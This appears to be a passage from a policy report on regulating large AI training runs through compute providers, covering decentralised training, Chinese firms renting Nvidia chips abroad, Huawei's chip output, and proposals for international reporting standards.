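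A developer might also split the work in parallel by linking clusters rented from several cloud providers. Each provider would still have a record of its own part.

### Many owners and no provider

Pooling chips from many small owners removes the concentrated intermediary, at least in principle. A thousand owners with 40 chips each could supply a training run that no compute provider hosts, and each owner would fall below any reporting threshold for large clusters.

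Decentralised training projects have so far still relied on some central services. In Pluralis-8B, a program called the Authorizer admitted every machine and assigned it a slice of the model, and Pluralis itself hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, and its organisers know only that at least 70 participants took part, but all participants exchanged results through storage at one company, Cloudflare. Kryś and colleagues found no fully decentralised training system in 2025, although some developers were aiming for one. As long as training runs have an organiser, a law could require that organiser to report them.

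An open project is also hard to keep secret. It has to advertise for participants, and the organisers of both 2026 runs published their methods. A regulator would therefore probably hear about a large public run even if nobody filed a report. A developer that wanted to hide a run would have to recruit hardware owners privately, and would probably prefer a few large ones to thousands of strangers. Stopping a public run would be harder than finding out about it. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a network without a central point, participants can replace a machine that drops out, and there would be nobody an official could order to switch the run off.

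### Reinforcement learning and inference

Training needs a single cluster mainly during pretraining, when the model learns from a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into producing answers for the model to learn from. A site producing these answers needs a recent copy of the model, which Epoch AI reports can usually be two to five updates old. The site sends back only text, which takes up little space, and doesn't have to wait for the other sites.

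INTELLECT-2, a 2025 model from the start-up Prime Intellect, was trained on answers from more than 800 machines. The machines that produced answers did about four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations had the same proportions, only 10²⁶ operations would need a tightly connected cluster. The other 4 × 10²⁶ could run at dozens of sites and would look like ordinary inference to each provider.

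A reporting rule should therefore state whether the answers count towards a run's total. If they don't count, a developer could fall below the threshold without trying to evade the rule. If they do count, the provider with the central cluster can't calculate the total on its own, so the regulator again needs combined records or the developer's report.

The evidence that distributed training works well over the internet is mixed. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may be the training method in general. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place. Developers of frontier models also have a reason to use fewer sites, because every site that produces answers needs a copy of the weights, which could be stolen.

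Serving a finished model is even easier to spread out than training one. Each copy runs on a small group of chips and needs no contact with the others, so a company could serve millions of people from a hundred modest sites. A threshold based on an owner's total computing would cover this, but one based on the size of a single cluster would not. Sceptics of compute governance also have their strongest case here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who considers AI computing "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require control of all such computing, which he regards as unrealistic at best. The training runs conducted over the internet so far count against his view for frontier training. He may well be right about running models whose weights anyone can download, although serving millions of users still takes a great many chips.

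### Small blocks of uncovered chips

In the earlier example, a rule with 80 per cent coverage passed the uncovered-capacity test if no uncovered owner had more than 5,000 chips. A developer would need nearly two years to train on one such owner's chips, unless it could combine chips from several owners, which low-communication training makes possible.

At the same estimated loss, 13 owners with 5,000 H100s each could complete the equivalent of a 10²⁶ run in 90 days. The extra computing would cost about $107 million. In that example, at least 1,760 owners lie outside the rule, so a developer would need to persuade fewer than 1% of them. The rule would still raise the developer's costs and the number of people who could report the developer, but regulators could no longer rely on small clusters being useless for large runs.

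Regulators could respond by covering smaller clusters. If the largest exempt cluster had 750 chips, the developer would need clusters from about 130 owners. But as many as 17,000 firms outside the five hyperscalers could have more than 750 chips, and the regulator would lose most of the advantage of supervising a few large companies. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain dangerous AI development, accepts that lower limits would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive. It suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters before lowering the limits. A memory cap would work against methods such as DiLoCo, in which every site holds the whole model, but would be much less effective against the approach in Pluralis-8B, where each machine holds only part of it.

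*The Closing Window* also suggests that internet companies look for unusual data transfers between sites, or that intelligence agencies search for hidden training runs, though it says a competent adversary might defeat the first measure. Training methods that cut data traffic between sites a hundredfold leave less for internet companies to notice. Unlike asking a few large providers about their largest customers, both measures would also involve watching many people who have nothing to do with AI.

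## Moving to foreign providers and non-US chips

Splitting a training run among many small clusters wastes a lot of computing, so a developer may find it easier to move the whole run to a provider in another country. If that provider uses American chips, the US government can still influence it through the chip supply, which is how the November 2026 rule works. The US government has very little influence over a provider that uses Chinese chips.

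Nearly all the evidence on moving abroad concerns Chinese companies that rented foreign machines because they couldn't buy the same chips at home. No government appears to have required compute providers to report large training runs, so no developer has had to leave a country to avoid such a rule. The Chinese cases show how practical it is to work abroad and who notices, but not how many developers would move to avoid being reported.

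### Renting restricted chips abroad

The surge in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand is only rough evidence of rental. Individual cases are more informative, because import totals don't separate chips that Chinese customers rent in those countries from chips that are later smuggled into China. According to National Law Review, both probably happened.

In 2024 Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Reuters journalists found the purchase by reading more than 50 Chinese procurement documents, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. At least 11 state-linked Chinese bodies had sought restricted technology or cloud services. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for about ten weeks, far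 too little computing to reach any of the compute thresholds. The university bought the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon's records may have named only Yunda.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, cites this purchase as a reason to impose know-your-customer duties on cloud companies. Those duties would have revealed the university only if they also covered resellers.

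A Chinese developer rented about 300 servers in Malaysia, and in March 2025 four of its engineers flew there with 80 terabytes of training data in their suitcases. The developer had first signed up through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to audit users more strictly, the data centre, which knew who the developer was, helped to hide its identity by asking it to use a Malaysian company instead. Both expected that company to attract less scrutiny (Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*).

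In Jakarta, the telecom company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia chips for about $100 million, only after it had found a customer for them, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. Hindustan Times' *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* recounts that the Wall Street Journal traced the deal and found no evidence that it broke US law. The racks hold about 2,300 chips with a combined 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold that BIS set a year later.

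Other rentals are large enough for frontier training. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese provider. Those chips have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly 100 days. Tencent also has a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia (Jacobs, *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*).

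| Case | Who brought it to light | Would honest provider records have named the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Reuters | Yes, but perhaps only the reseller's |
| Chinese developer in Malaysia | Wall Street Journal | Yes at first, later only with a check on ownership |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | Wall Street Journal | Yes |
| Tencent and Oracle | Press reports | Yes |
| Moonshot in Thailand | The White House | Yes, if another company ran the servers |
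| Megaspeed | US Commerce Department | Not if the chips had left the building |

The Moonshot case is less clear than the others. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer of acquiring servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, probably for training. If Moonshot ran the servers itself, no independent provider had records to check.

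The case of Megaspeed, the data centre company under investigation for alleged smuggling, is different because the question is where the chips went, which a customer list wouldn't show. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia has opened its own inquiry (The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026)). Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips and says it has hired an American law firm to inventory its GPUs.

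In most of the rentals, someone at the data centre or reseller knew who the customer was but had no duty to tell a regulator. This supports the argument that providers hold useful information. But most of these companies believed this business was legal, so they had little reason to falsify their records. The Malaysian data centre's behaviour suggests that records may become less reliable once a provider could lose its customer because of them.

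#### The total amount rented

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. If cloud companies track the total, they don't publish it, and according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* they are not known to share it with the US government.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, including rented chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI counts alleged diversions of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to a quarter of what China had legally imported or made itself. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.5 million H100 equivalents in China, which would leave 1.3 million rented abroad. With ChinaTalk's range, the rented total could be from 0.3 to 3.3 million. The two sources may also refer to different dates, so this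 is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### The first weeks of the November 2026 rule

By 12 November, before the rule appeared, some Chinese companies had contacted data centres about reserving Nvidia chips, and a large Chinese cloud company was discussing whether to do the same (Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026)). After the rule came out, Moonshot dropped a $150 million rental in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, compared with the usual 15 per cent.

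Moonshot had also discussed renting 8,000 or more Nvidia chips in Europe, in talks that continued after the White House accused it of using chips in Thailand. The company was willing to change countries but still wanted Nvidia hardware. A rule that applies to the chips wherever they are can still cover such a customer after it moves, unlike a rule that applies only to providers in one country.

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. Aolani, a cloud company that had a contract with ByteDance, was losing its financing as banks stopped issuing credit. Some chip sellers now refuse any provider that rents even one GPU to a Chinese company (Leon, *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*).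 The rule allows up to 757 H100s without a licence. The sellers find it safer to refuse a customer than to judge the risk, like banks that report too many transactions. These refusals may keep chips from Chinese companies, but they also remove the small rentals that a regulator could have supervised.

Providers appear able to replace some of the lost business. Asian data centres are offering their capacity to American customers, and the rental price of a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, still 58 per cent more than a year earlier (The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*). The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing capacity. Its chief executive says prices were already falling in October, so the rule can't explain the whole drop. One Singapore-based company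 told the Financial Times that it was difficult to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

Moving a training run abroad also takes work. The engineers who flew to Malaysia had spent more than eight weeks preparing their data and program because they expected changes to be difficult once the data had left China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* adds that a tenant may have to share capacity and wait for the operator's schedule. Companies accepted the extra work and delays to get much better chips, but they might not do so just to avoid filing a form.

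### The output and speed of Chinese chips

China is the only large alternative for a developer that gives up American hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million in 2026. Huawei's 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the share would be only 6 per cent.

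Other Chinese companies add to the supply. Tom's Hardware reports forecasts of about a million chips from Alibaba and Baidu and 300,000 from Cambricon. It puts China's total supply at up to 3.5 million, a million of them made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million.

Epoch AI's figures show how much the gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, depends on the kind of work.

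| | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 4-bit operations per second | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 8 | 4 |
| Approximate price | $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) |
| Trillion operations per second per dollar | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Gigabytes per second per dollar | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Training depends mostly on calculation speed, and Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much of it per dollar. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights again and again to write an answer. The two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) similarly estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs when running models but eight to ten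 when training them.

#### Fabrication and memory

Manufacturing limits hold Huawei back. China can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make its own machines until after 2030.

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even that could be too high in the short run. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes 240,000 chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, but Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making such memory in volume.

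SMIC's capacity seems to be less of a limit on the number of chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that capacity at 60,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that Huawei's processors would need at most 20,000 a month for millions of dies. However, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the developer DeepSeek, told investors that advanced manufacturing capacity was the main constraint, and that the constraint would take about five years to ease, according to UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026).

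China's small share of world output doesn't rule out a single large training run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in about 49 days. At the same rate, completing a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 113,000 chips, roughly a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A national champion could probably assemble that many, but a foreign developer hoping to avoid its own regulator would have to compete for them with Chinese companies that already can't get enough.

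### Models trained on Chinese chips

The strongest claim so far comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-weight model, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Because the model uses only about 48 billion weights for each token, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its training took about 10²⁵ operations, around the EU's threshold. They consider Meituan's account feasible and internally consistent, but nobody can verify it independently, and the model performs below the leading models.

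There is only limited evidence for the common description of DeepSeek's V4 as a Huawei-trained model. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training. They may have been used only for later stages, such as reinforcement learning. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei chips, enough to serve its users and do much of the later training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find no proof that V4 was pretrained on Huawei chips, and think DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

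Some Western commentators consider Moonshot's Kimi K3 a frontier model, but the same analysts estimate that its pretraining took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming it used as much text as LongCat. If they are right, a developer could train a model of this class on Chinese chips in under two months without reaching the American threshold. Chinese hardware is therefore a better substitute for US chips than its share of world output suggests, at least for developers that design their models around its limits.

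### China's government and its own providers

The Chinese government could regulate AI through compute providers at least as easily as the American government could. A few domestic companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent, spend the most on AI infrastructure in China. Foreign companies play a small part in the market, and Amazon was only the sixth-largest cloud provider there in 2024, according to VOA. This suggests that the market is fairly concentrated, though a ranking doesn't show how much of it the top few companies hold.

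Beijing already tells large computing users which chips to buy. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, describes a ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres that were less than 30 per cent complete. UDN, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned large AI users that those who refused domestic chips were traitors. Beijing could presumably use the same authority to require these companies to report who uses their chips.

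If a developer moved its training to Alibaba's cloud in China, on Huawei chips, American and European regulators would have no authority over the provider and no chip supply to withhold. They could only restrict the finished model in their own markets or ask Beijing for the provider's records. But the developer would have to trust a Chinese company with its model, which should deter most Western firms.

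### National computing programmes

Many governments are paying for computing capacity of their own, partly to depend less on American cloud companies. Most of them buy American chips.

Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in 2025 with EU funding, has about 24,000 Nvidia superchips. If they performed like H100s and ran nothing else, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly five months. The EU also plans "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and one of these could finish the same run in 34 days.

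Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are building very large data centers that use Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s to each company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

India's government subsidises access to some 38,000 chips, most of them American. Private companies own and run the machines, and the government does not operate a national cluster.

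Japan's government has subsidised domestic cloud companies such as Sakura Internet, which rents out Nvidia GPUs. The national supercomputer, Fugaku, runs on processors from the Japanese company Fujitsu, but its planned successor will add Nvidia GPUs.

These programmes create independent operators, but those operators still depend on others for chips. A European developer could use a gigafactory without giving any American company a record of its work. The US government could still block sales of the next generation of chips to the gigafactory, though this would be a drastic step to take against an ally to obtain a customer list. European regulators would gain more, because they would have direct authority over a large provider.

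### Common standards for providers

Countries could agree to impose the same duties, so that a developer gains nothing by moving. The usual model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989. It publishes standards against money laundering, its members review one another's systems, and it lists countries with serious weaknesses, but it can't pass laws. Banks elsewhere then examine business from the listed countries more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive.

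A version for compute would need a common threshold, one definition of who owns a customer, and a way to send a provider's report to the customer's home government. Chip sellers could take the role that foreign banks have in finance and ask for more evidence before shipping to a listed country.

The number of countries that must join an agreement depends on the threshold. Few countries have a cluster of 100,000 chips, so an agreement among perhaps a dozen governments could cover nearly all such clusters, whereas almost any country could host 750 chips. An agreement on frontier training would therefore be much easier to complete than one to control every rental covered by the 2026 rule.

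China is the obstacle in either case. It belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, so political rivalry doesn't rule out common standards. But governments broadly agree that money laundering is a crime, whereas American officials treat Chinese AI development itself as a threat. China has little reason to help enforce a system that also limits its access to chips.

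### Access to chips in return for oversight

The other proposal is to sell chips only to data centres that accept supervision. The November 2026 rule works partly this way, as did the Gulf approvals. The licences for selling certain chips to China itself do too, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes them as a move from strict exclusion to managed access. The American AI Exports Program adds an inducement. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes it as packaging American technology, infrastructure and security standards for sale abroad while the government reviews chip exports more strictly.

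A data centre will accept these conditions as long as American chips are worth more to it than the alternative after the cost of compliance. For training, Nvidia's advantage of 3.4 to 1 per dollar is large enough that data centres could accept quite burdensome conditions. For running models, the B300 and the Ascend 950DT offer the same bandwidth per dollar, so even a small burden might be enough to make a buyer switch to Huawei if it had chips to sell. Conditional access should therefore work better for supervising training than for supervising use.

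The United States can obtain oversight in exchange for chips only if the buyer's government also lets its companies import them. Tom's Hardware reports that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

### Whether restriction speeds up substitutes

Stricter conditions may encourage the development of rival chips, which would weaken the conditions. Some evidence supports this objection. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that the rollout of Chinese chips seemingly accelerated as US controls tightened. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). Chinese manufacturers plan to increase advanced production from about 30,000 wafers a month to more than 500,000 by 2030,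 according to UDN.

The head of a Thai technology company said in 2025 that Thailand might have to adopt Chinese technology if it lost access to Western chips (Bangkok Post's *Jitters over ban on AI chip exports*). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the Biden administration's limits on chip exports could produce the rival set of technologies they were meant to prevent.

However, sales of Chinese chips might have grown quickly anyway. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and demand for AI computing has risen everywhere. Beijing held back imports of the H200 after the United States had relaxed its controls, which is better evidence that China's policy doesn't depend only on American restrictions.

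Huawei also can't quickly make more chips to meet extra demand. It already sells everything it can make, and memory supply limits its output. A Malaysian data centre that switched from Nvidia in 2026 would join a long queue, and Tan notes that Chinese providers have a severe shortage of chips to export. Higher prices and guaranteed customers should still attract investment. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the Chinese memory maker CXMT, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. The main drawback of restriction would then appear around 2030, when new factories could supply buyers that today have no alternative supplier.

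The evidence partly supports the objection. Restrictions probably give Chinese chipmakers more money and more committed customers, but those chipmakers can't yet replace Nvidia for many buyers abroad. A reporting duty should lead to less switching than a ban, since customers can keep their chips if they identify themselves. However, some suppliers now refuse all Chinese customers, which makes the effect of the November rule closer to that of a ban.

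Retaliation is a more immediate problem. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. China makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, by Tan's figure, and the American defence industry needs them. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry indicated that it might retaliate again (The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*).

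#### How readily customers move

Prices give some idea of how much Chinese buyers prefer Nvidia. A B300 rack that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Some buyers would evidently rather pay almost five times the normal price than use what Huawei could offer. But these are the most eager buyers in a market short of every kind of chip, so the price is weak evidence of what a company that can choose freely would do.

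Chinese companies could also move to American data centres, which would help American regulators. Tan had predicted that a restriction covering only data centres abroad, as the November rule does, would push them there. Tan thinks they have avoided the United States so far because its government can more easily collect intelligence there. If they rent in Virginia after losing access in Malaysia, they must value the chips more than secrecy. Existing operators have until February 2027 to obtain licences, and much of the evidence on where these customers go will come after that.
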